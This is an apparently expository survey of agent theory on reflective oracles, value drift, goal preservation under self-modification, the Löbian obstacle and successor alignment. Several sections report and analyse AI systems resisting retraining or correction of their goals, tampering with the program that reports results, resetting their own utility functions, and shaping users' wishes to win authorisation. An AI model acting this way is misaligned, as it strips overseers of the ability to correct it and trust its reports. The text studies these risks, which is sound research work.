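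Exploration is dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Suppose Leo's fear is correct and any change brings zero reward forever. A Bayesian Leo would stay safe, but a Leo who used Thompson sampling would still draw the other hypothesis 1% of the time. After 300 draws, the chance that he had lost all future reward would be 95%.

The theorem does not count this as a failure. Its standard, asymptotic optimality, requires that

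$$\mathbb E\big[V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\big]\to 0$$

where *h_t* is the history up to round *t*, *V*^π is the agent's expected future reward and *V*\* is the best that any strategy could still achieve from there. Once Leo is ruined, both are zero and so is the gap between them. A set of players who have all destroyed their own prospects is in equilibrium by this standard. It is therefore a poor safety guarantee for a machine that could do irreversible damage.

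### One oracle for everybody

Both papers assume that all players consult the same oracle, and their results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each car's program asks the oracle whether the other car is more likely to keep left, then keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle could consistently answer yes to both programs, so that both cars keep left, or no to both, so that both keep right. It could also toss a fair coin for each answer. These are three different reflective oracles, and the choice among them determines the equilibrium before either program runs. Cars that share either of the first two oracles pass safely, but if one car consults the "left" oracle and the other the "right" oracle, they crash.

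Players with different oracles can't count on learning to predict each other either. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every strategy belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. Each class is countable, so none can contain every strategy, and one player's strategy may be missing from another's hypotheses. They call the shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be a reasonable model of members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, but a household robot and its owner fit neither description very well.

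A partial defence is that ordinary computable strategies belong to every such class, so a player with any reflective oracle could learn to predict opponents who have none. But real machines would have to use approximations, and two approximations might settle on different answers. Building them by the search described above would also take an enormous amount of computation. At stage 10, each of ten answers has 1,025 possible values, giving about 10^30 combinations, and the result would still cover only ten queries.

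Convergence to equilibrium also does not guarantee cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting forever is an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are, and the theorems do not show that players will reach a better one instead.

### Bayes-Savage agents

Bayes-Savage agents are a proposed alternative that does not use an oracle. Their hypotheses are allowed to be incomplete, like those of infra-Bayesian agents. The hope is that an agent too small to simulate another agent of its own size can still notice some true regularities in the other's behaviour.

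The two kinds of agent differ in how they choose. Instead of the worst expected reward over the set Φ of distributions that a hypothesis allows, a Bayes-Savage agent looks at regret, here the difference between what it gets and what it could have got if it had known the distribution. It picks the strategy *s*, which may randomise, whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_s\;\max_{\mu\in\Phi}\Big[\max_{s'}\mathbb E_\mu u(s')-\mathbb E_\mu u(s)\Big]$$

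Here *u* is the agent's utility and *s*′ is any alternative strategy. Suppose Nora knows nothing about Leo, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If she plays heads with probability *q*, her regret is 1 − *q* if Leo plays heads and *q* if he plays tails. Her maximum regret is lowest when *q* = 1/2, so she tosses a fair coin and needs no oracle to break a tie.

Minimising regret also encourages exploration. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and another pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward would never try the second machine. Over ten rounds its regret could be 5, whereas trying the second machine once and then playing the better one would limit its regret to at most 0.5.

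If the agent reapplies the rule after each observation, it may abandon its original plan, so it has to fix its whole plan in advance. The proposal is also still only a research plan. It includes no proof that Bayes-Savage agents reach an equilibrium when they play each other, and no practical algorithm for them.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, whereas AIXI's hypotheses cover only its surroundings. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about other agents, particularly if those agents may run the same program as it does.

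This changes what counts as a best response in the prisoner's dilemma. Take the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose an agent plays once and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player is an exact copy that will do whatever it does. Otherwise, the other player cooperates half the time. If its own choice does not alter that 50%, the agent's expected rewards are

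$$\text{cooperate: }\;0.5\times3+0.5\times1.5=2.25$$

$$\text{defect: }\;0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$$

so it cooperates. With only a 40% chance of a copy, the figures would be 2.1 and 2.2, and it would defect.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting, since neither copy can influence the other. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities, as the theory requires, and do not easily represent causal interventions.

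They prove that such agents, if they have a grain of truth and give every history nonzero probability, converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. Copies can cooperate in such an equilibrium, but they don't have to. In one example, short-sighted players who repeat the game come to cooperate if their prior probability of being copies is above a threshold and to defect if it is below. They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses raises this prior, since a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two different programs. The prior may still be below the threshold in a particular game.

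To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to universes. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a single Bayesian mixture over programs that may consult the mixture's own predictions. Its oracle answers questions only about those predictions, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds *p*. When a program never stops, the inductor leaves out the missing probability instead of dividing it arbitrarily.

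In exchange, every agent that uses the inductor must have the same prior, and a program may make only a limited number of queries for each action, which rules out perfect planning over an infinite future. The agents still converge if they look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is not enough in general. For any fixed number, Meulemans and colleagues construct a simplicity-based prior and a computable environment in which dogmatic beliefs keep the agent from ever approaching its best response, even though its prior contains a grain of truth.

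## Which changes of values count as drift

The agents built on reflective oracles keep revising their forecasts, but their utility functions never change. The values of real AI systems can change when developers retrain them, under the pressure of long tasks, or when the systems build their own successors, as they may one day do. Whether a change counts as value drift depends on whose values one tracks, over what period, and against which standard.

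### Choosing a standard

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to put convenience before security. At first it picks the convenient option in 95% of the cases where the two conflict, but a week later it does so in only 60%. Let *V*₀ and *V*₁ stand for what the agent pursues at the start and at the end, and let d(V, S) be the share of decisions on which *V* disagrees with a standard *S*. The agent has drifted from *S* if

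$$d(V_1,S)>d(V_0,S)$$

The agent's disagreement with the operator's instruction rose from 5% to 40%, so it drifted by that standard. But if its developers had trained it to put security first, its disagreement with their intention fell from 95% to 60%, which they would count as an improvement. If the standard *S* is the agent's original goal *V*₀, any change is drift. The standard could also be what the agent would endorse on reflection, which might match the operator's instruction, the developers' intention or neither.

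The numbers are invented, but *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding agents. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with strongly held values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values.

Whether a change counts as drift also depends on where the measurement starts. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models play the members of a society, with values taken from survey data. The study compares each character's values in its first two conversations with its values over the whole history. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted, and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the society's mix of values moved away from the survey, and rare combinations became more common. A character that departed from its assigned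 values in its first conversation would not count as having drifted, because the measurement starts there.

An agent that stays the same can also become misaligned, because people's goals change, as *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents on requests that a simulated user revises along the way, and their scores fall. The agents often drop a cancelled goal correctly, but in one set of tasks they commonly attach a replacement value to the wrong setting. The paper calls this "intent drift", but the intent that changes is the user's, and the agent fails to keep up.

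### How values come to change

Further training is the most direct cause. The forum post *The alignment stability problem* argues that if an agent keeps learning after release, its alignment will effectively shift, even if it never deliberately changes its preferences. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain that this depends on how a mind stores its goals. If the goal is a separate utility function, learning new facts may not change it. People seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AI system does the same, anything it learns might change its values. A goal also depends on the concepts that define it, so an ontological crisis can cause drift. If an AI built to make diamonds starts counting moissanite as diamond, it will pursue something new even though nobody has edited its utility function.

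*The alignment stability problem* warns that an agent with several goals might end up with only one of them after enough reflection and self-modification. *Value drift threat models* observes that people care about fun but often leave it out when they write moral philosophy, because they feel they must justify every thought to others. An AI system might likewise leave out some of its everyday values when it designs a successor.

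Small risks of loss add up over a chain of successors. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its concern for people intact, the chance that the concern survives 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Value drift threat models* predicts that the surviving traits will be those useful almost anywhere, such as building tools and seeking power. Christiano, as quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, thinks an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would tend to pass the distortion on, but he expects a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, to build successors that share the overseer's real preferences.

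Selection can shift the values of a population even if no member's values change. If one in every 100 copies of an agent cares about acquiring computers, and those copies multiply 10% faster per round than the others, they will be in the majority after 49 rounds, even though every copy has kept its original goal.

Finally, an agent may depart from its goal during a single long run. *Agent Drift* (2026) emphasises that this happens without any change to the model's weights. The agent's earlier outputs become part of the text it reads next, so a small departure can lead to a larger one.

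### Changes that only resemble drift

In goal misgeneralisation, the goal was wrong from the start and new conditions reveal it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent and destroy any monster that collides with it. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so it did well by collecting shields. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples than it could have.

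The agent's policy never changed, but someone watching one long game would see its behaviour go from sensible to senseless, which looks like drift. Agents trained on 100-step games had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and they switched to apples.

An experimenter can often distinguish drift from an earlier flaw in the goal by putting an earlier copy of the agent in the new conditions. If the earlier copy behaves just as badly, the goal was already wrong. If it behaves well, something has changed since.

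The test is harder to interpret for drift within a run. A fresh copy of the network will behave like the drifted agent if it is given the whole history of the run, and as the agent did at the start if it is not. If "the agent" means the network, its rule for turning histories into actions was always flawed, and the long run only exposed the flaw. If it means the running process with its memory, its goal has changed. Clearing the memory would undo that change but leave the network's flaw in place, which retraining on long histories would address.

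A change of plan is not drift if the goal stays fixed. A diamond maker that abandons its mine and builds a chemical plant may have found a more efficient way to make diamonds. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a bug in a login system. The agent is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries.

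The same work defines task drift as a change in the governing objective that no authenticated source has authorised. An agent that accepts an authorised correction has therefore not drifted. For example, when developers retrain an agent to pursue a better goal, it departs from its original goal while still following their intention.

Authorisation is a weaker safeguard if the agent can influence the people who give it, because an agent that shaped its user's wishes and then obeyed them would have permission for everything it did. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet bringing family photographs to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The valet can sway the will just by choosing which photographs to put on top. Suppose the billionaire is also going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but remembers his prime inaccurately.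 The valet could then defer to the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

### The Russian nobleman and the pill

People face a similar problem with their own later selves. In *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

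Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, so the friend need not heed his later pleas. The older Russian is thinking clearly, and people normally believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. His wife can accept this and still refuse him only if she thinks she made her promise to his earlier self, who no longer exists.

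The young man would call the change in the older man's ideals drift, while the older man would say he had changed his mind. In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as "his later self". In the 1984 version, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989), the phrase is "his corrupted later self". Calling him corrupted assumes that the young man's standard is the right one.

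Beck objects that Parfit applies his view of selves unevenly. If the two men are different enough that the older one cannot release the wife from her promise, the younger one had no right to sign away land that only the older one would inherit. The wife has also changed over about twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. And the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, so he may have kept some of his right to release her. The objection is strong, and the fact that a value came first does not show that it should prevail.

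An AI assistant could be in the wife's position. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot tell from the new request alone whether she is like the smoker or like the Russian.

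LessWrong's *Preference stability* describes a simpler case, a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead to more murders. After taking it, he would approve of his new values, so approval after a change cannot show that the change was acceptable rather than drift. Approval beforehand is better evidence, though people often have to give it without knowing the result. Someone who decides to have a child or study abroad may expect their values to change and still welcome the process.

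### Moral progress and deliberation

Trusting the earlier self also means counting some improvements as drift. The abolition of slavery, for example, was drift by the standards of a slaveholding society. The EA Forum entry on value drift says that drift can be desirable, since people may become wiser. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that present human preferences are the right target for AI at all, and point out that some people are sociopaths and sadists. However, *Value drift threat models* warns that an AI system might notice its values shifting and attribute the shift to correct moral reasoning, as people do with the change in attitudes to slavery.

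Carroll and colleagues show why a formal model may not distinguish progress from corruption. They represent a person's state of mind, including preferences and beliefs, by θ. An AI system chooses its actions to maximise

$$R_\theta(1)+R_\theta(2)+\cdots+R_\theta(H)$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, and *R*_θ(*t*) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step *t*. The designers have to choose which θ to judge by. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates each showing at −100 before he changes and at 100 afterward.

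Judged by Bob's original preferences, ten steps of constant exposure to the conspiracy theories total −1,000, so the system should leave him alone. If he instead judges each step by his preferences at that moment, the first showing scores −100 and the other nine total +900, so the system should convert him. If Bob were a slaveholder and the conspiracy theories were the testimony of enslaved people, the mathematics would be identical, but many readers would want the conversion to happen. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right standard.

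They compare eight standards and find flaws in all of them. Serving a person's initial preferences can lock in a bad starting point, since a system that first meets Bob after his conversion would work to keep him converted. It can also cause the change in preferences that the standard is meant to ignore. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant motivates him to become one, he will dislike the life. A more cautious standard allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

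One response is that some drift is just an agent making its values consistent. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the state in which someone's general principles and particular judgements fit together, after revisions to both. A slaveholder who thinks slavery is acceptable but also believes that all people have equal rights must give up one of these views to be consistent. If he rejects slavery, he improves by a standard he already held. An agent that could never drift would be stuck with such contradictions. But the slaveholder could also become consistent by giving up his belief in equal rights, so consistency alone doesn't determine which way his values change.

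In the comments on Armstrong's post, the writer Wei Dai raises the opposing worry that errors could compound, because nothing pulls the user back towards the original values. Dai imagines an AI system that honestly offers to lay out the arguments for and against some value. Its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, but it presents the arguments so clearly that they are very convincing. The user could question it at length, get honest answers and still adopt a wrong value.

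Christiano wants the system to influence its user's values only in ways the user wants, and does not expect the system to eliminate moral error. He asks whether drift from AI is much more serious than drift from other technology. Dai answers that once superintelligent systems exist, they may mediate nearly all human interaction. Christiano still finds it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries have caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will.

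Random errors accumulate more slowly than errors that consistently point in the same direction. If each round of deliberation moves someone's values by one unit in a random direction, those values will typically be about 100 units from where they started after 10,000 rounds. If each round also moves them 0.1 units in a constant direction, that movement alone adds up to 1,000 units. Dai's worry is therefore most serious for a bias that an AI system repeats in every conversation with every user.

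Christiano does not regard corrigibility as a solution to this. *The alignment stability problem* quotes him as saying that, even with corrigibility, "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?" would be an open question. In his post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he suggests letting AI systems compete for money and power on people's behalf, so that people can work out what they want at their own pace. According to a comment in the discussion, the value lost to bad deliberation is about as important as AI alignment, and the problem receives, at a guess, 10 to 100 times less investment.

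### Error correction and lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital agents could keep their goals far more stable than people can. A computer can store a goal as digits and keep several copies. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given digit, the chance that most copies have that digit wrong is about three in a trillion. Storing the copies far apart protects them from local disasters such as earthquakes. But these measures protect only the stored data, and a perfectly reliable machine could still change its goals because of what it learns.

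Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards against this problem for an institution that runs many AI systems. The institution could often reset each system to an earlier, well-tested state. When a new dilemma arose, it could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and let them vote. If nine copies each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging the case, the majority would be wrong only about 0.09% of the time. Voting would not help if all nine had the same bias, so they recommend it only for drift that is effectively random.

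The institution would also have to tell drift from a proper response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three grounds for suspicion:

- The new judgement plainly contradicts clearly stated original values.
- A faithful summary of it would convince a less-informed version of the system that it breaks a rule that version never wanted broken.
- It depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that the system itself considers irrelevant.

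The first two tests use the original values as the standard, so an institution founded by committed slaveholders would have flagged abolition as drift. The order test does not favour the founders in this way, but it would not detect a bias that affected every copy equally.

An institution that feared drift enough could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether, so that even incoherent values might last. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that institutions run by aligned, human-level AI could pursue a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. The result could be global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible and are very unlikely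 to adopt any others. They write that this could be an existential catastrophe if the values were bad.

Stability could also protect basic rights, or prevent anyone from locking in something worse. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later generations could then correct the founders' mistakes, but the subtly biased persuasion that Dai describes could also change the institution through those sources.

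## Whether an agent would keep its goals when it changes itself

An institution can guard its AI systems' goals from outside. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would also protect their own utility functions from modification, whatever their goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this tendency goal-content integrity. If Omohundro is right, capable agents will try to prevent value drift, but people will find it hard to correct an agent that has the wrong goal.

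### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in 2008. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of that presentation, he imagines an arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted. If it saw this coming, it would refuse, for reasons that have nothing to do with books in particular:

1. The agent predicts the results of its actions, including actions that change its own software.
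2. It judges those results by the goal it has now.
3. A future self with a different goal would achieve less of the present goal.
4. The agent takes the action it judges best, and it has the means to do so.

A change of goal affects everything the agent does afterward, so even a subtle one may look very harmful in advance. Omohundro expects agents to welcome most other changes, because an improvement such as a faster algorithm also helps with everything that follows. He doubts that designers could forbid self-modification, because an agent without access to its own code might build a proxy to run the forbidden computation.

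An agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by changing it, and Omohundro lists three such cases. An agent might have the odd goal of maximising how long its stored utility function is zero, which it could achieve only by changing that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose a rival can steal 30 of a machine's 100 diamonds, and if the machine retaliates, it loses 10 more and the rival loses 50. A machine that cares only about diamonds would not retaliate, and the rival knows it. If the machine visibly changes its utility function to value revenge, the rival leaves it alone and the machine keeps all 100 diamonds.

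*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which hardship could lead an agent to change its goal. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one would rather adopt a new goal that keeps part of the old one than be completely destroyed. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal. The argument therefore supports the slightly weaker conclusion that an agent keeps its goal when keeping it serves that goal.

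### Three ways to value the future

The first two premises are true of only some designs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action and the policy or utility function it will use next. The paper compares three ways the agent might value its future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

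In one example from the literature, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it reset its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent wins 60% of its games if it keeps its original utility function and 10% if it resets it. By the original function, keeping it is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 and resetting it is worth 1. By the new function, resetting is worth 10, because the agent gets a utility of 1 from every game.

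| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its goal | Value it gives to resetting its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Reset |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The realistic agent's rule for valuing an action *a* after a history *h* is

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb E\big[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma\,V_{\text{now}}^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here *h*′ is the history after the agent has acted and seen the result, γ is the discount factor, and π′ is the policy that the action installs. *V* is the expected utility from then on if the agent follows π′, still measured by its current utility function.

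Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so a policy that would do worse than the current one after any of them would have a lower expected value, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. Hibbard had earlier proved a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains from the change. Everitt and colleagues show that without this condition, the agent may still rewrite itself when it is indifferent, but only in harmless ways.

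An agent is not automatically realistic. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to optimise its utility at each time step, as in reinforcement learning, can give it the hedonistic incentive. Agents that treat the world as separate from themselves, as AIXI does, are typically ignorant and might accidentally damage their own circuits.

If the realistic agent's designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the goal, and some language models have resisted retraining in experiments. If the designers wanted its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A chess agent whose utility depends on reported results might keep its goal but tamper with the program that reports the results.

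### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it falls slightly short. Their ε-optimiser picks an action whose expected total utility is within ε of the best available. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no agent can expect more than 1/(1−γ) in total. If the agent can modify itself, they prove that its expected loss from step *t* onward is at most

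$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that some agents lose nearly this much. The bound grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ from step *t* onward counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a total loss of ε can tolerate enormous losses if they come late enough.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the tolerance ε is 0.1, where the maximum total value is 10. An agent replaces itself at every step with a successor. The first 44 versions work perfectly, and every later one does nothing useful. Discounted to the first step, the lost steps are worth 0.9^44 / 0.1, or about 0.097, so the plan is within the tolerance. But from step 45 onward, the agent loses everything it could have achieved. With γ at 0.5 and the same ε, the loss could begin at step 6.

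An agent that really cares so little about later steps loses almost nothing by its own standard. The result matters for people who care about the long run and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

The loss from errors in what the agent knows does not grow in this way. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however late one measures it. It preserves its slightly wrong utility function as faithfully as it would a correct one. The losses from wrong beliefs and excessive impatience also have limits that stay constant over time, though not always small ones. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65 out of 10.

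Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every self-modifying agent will do this badly, and they leave out any human who might step in and correct it. Their contrast with ordinary agents also depends on assuming that an agent that cannot modify itself is within ε of the best in every situation it meets, while requiring this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more careful about modifying itself, but its reasoning about those errors could go wrong too.

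### The Löbian obstacle

Even a perfect optimiser that wants to keep its goal needs some way to tell which successors will pursue that goal. A successor is worth building because it thinks better than the original, so the original cannot predict everything it will do. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a smarter future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict its actions. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not help, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could not know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing exactly what that self will do.

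According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then create further versions. In a purely logical setting, the agent would trust these later versions if it could prove that whatever they conclude is true.

Suppose a diamond maker called Mark 1 takes an action only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe for its goal. It is considering building Mark 2, which thinks faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system.

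1. To build Mark 2, Mark 1 must prove that whatever Mark 2 does will be safe.
2. Mark 1 knows that Mark 2 will take an action only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
3. Mark 1 therefore needs to prove in *T* that if *T* proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about a particular action only if *T* also proves that the action is safe.

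If □P means that *T* proves the statement *P*, the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

So Mark 1 cannot approve Mark 2's reasoning in general, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. If *T* could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, Löb's theorem would apply to every statement, including false ones. *T* would then prove that 1 = 0 and that every disastrous action is safe.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P* is true. Now add to *T* the assumption that *P* is false. The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove *P*, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. Gödel's result then implies that the enlarged system is inconsistent. Assuming that *P* is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so *T* proves *P*.

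### Tiling agents and partial answers

One way around the obstacle is to let each successor use a weaker system. If Mark 1 uses *T* plus an axiom that *T*'s proofs are reliable, it can approve a Mark 2 that uses *T* alone. An agent that began with ten layers of such axioms could approve a chain of ten successors. Each would have one layer fewer than the one before, and the tenth would have none left, so it could not approve a successor.

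Dropping the demand for proof creates a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. If it trusts its future self to press the button, it can leave the job until tomorrow. If it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They conclude that agents who trust their own reasoning in general are inconsistent, while agents who trust their future selves without a reason tend to be unreliable. The results that avoid both problems apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold.

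*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that is slightly wrong about what its future self would choose. The error carries through to the final result without growing, so if it is at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. This does not guarantee that the agent will tile. For that, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all self-modifications together. This condition is demanding, but Tětek and colleagues' example shows why a small fixed tolerance may not be enough.

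An agent might also pass on its goal to a successor without the restraint that made it safe. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which choose at random among, say, the best 1% of a set of actions that designers trust on average. This limits the danger from extreme actions that only look good. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, and building a successor that always takes the top-scoring action might be among its best 1% of actions.

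A successor that wants to help may also struggle to work out what its predecessor wanted. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to an adult trying to help a toddler. The toddler's picture of the world may not make sense, and the toddler can seem to want almost anything, depending on how the adult asks.

Developers of self-modifying agents now rely on tests more than proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, instead describes coding agents that edit their own code without such proofs, producing a branching tree of versions. Recent systems of this kind favour the versions that score best on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues find that these scores do not match a version's potential for further self-improvement. The scores are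 therefore a doubtful guide to the abilities of later versions, and they do not measure whether an agent's goals have changed.

### Agents with many loosely held goals

The agents in these theorems each have a single utility function. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) instead imagines a network with many motives, which he calls shards. Each shard is a tendency that training has strengthened in certain situations. In his example, trainers reward a robot for approaching diamonds while it learns to solve mazes, play games and do other tasks. The robot develops a strong diamond shard and weaker ones for winning games, gaining power and pleasing people.

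As the robot learns to predict itself, it learns how further training would change its motives. It rejects a plan that would weaken its interest in diamonds because it expects that plan to produce fewer diamonds. Omohundro's argument may therefore apply to an agent without an explicit utility function, provided one motive dominates the agent's choices and the agent can foresee the drift.

Turner's robot then has its own alignment problem, because it wants to become smarter, but further training could make it care less about diamonds, and new situations could strengthen its desire for power. He suggests that it might install tripwires that restore an earlier version after a harmful change, and that the shards might eventually agree on a stable utility function. He offers this as a plausible story and leaves several questions open, including whether the diamond shard would still work if the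 robot discovered that it was a program running on many servers, which could cause an ontological crisis.

Slow drift is harder to stop. Suppose a tripwire compares each version with the one before it and reacts if the diamond shard has weakened by more than 1%. If every update weakens the shard by 0.5%, the tripwire never reacts, but after 300 updates the shard has about 22% of its original strength (0.995^300). Comparing each version with the original would detect the loss, but only if the agent can still measure the same motive after its concepts have changed.

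An agent's weaker motives are even less protected. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* expects only an agent's most central goal to be stable, and does not consider even that guaranteed. The post itself suggests that a few motives may be far stronger than the rest, in which case a successor might inherit only a small fraction of what the agent cares about.

This could happen without any error in reasoning. In an invented example, an agent gives diamonds a weight of 0.9 and people's welfare a weight of 0.1. It can build a successor that produces 100 units of each, or one that produces 120 units of diamonds and no welfare. The first is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100, and the second 0.9 × 120 = 108. By its present values, the agent should build the second, which may not care about people at all. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to protect the combined value of its goals,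 but not each goal separately.

### When an agent cannot align its successor

If an agent cannot make a successor share its goal, it may be better off not building one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the system that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people.

He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward, but to the first AI it is a failure and a rival for metal. The first AI cannot copy just its real goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Copying the whole system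 exactly would avoid this problem, but every copy would be a competitor if the goal is "the metal that *I* bend".

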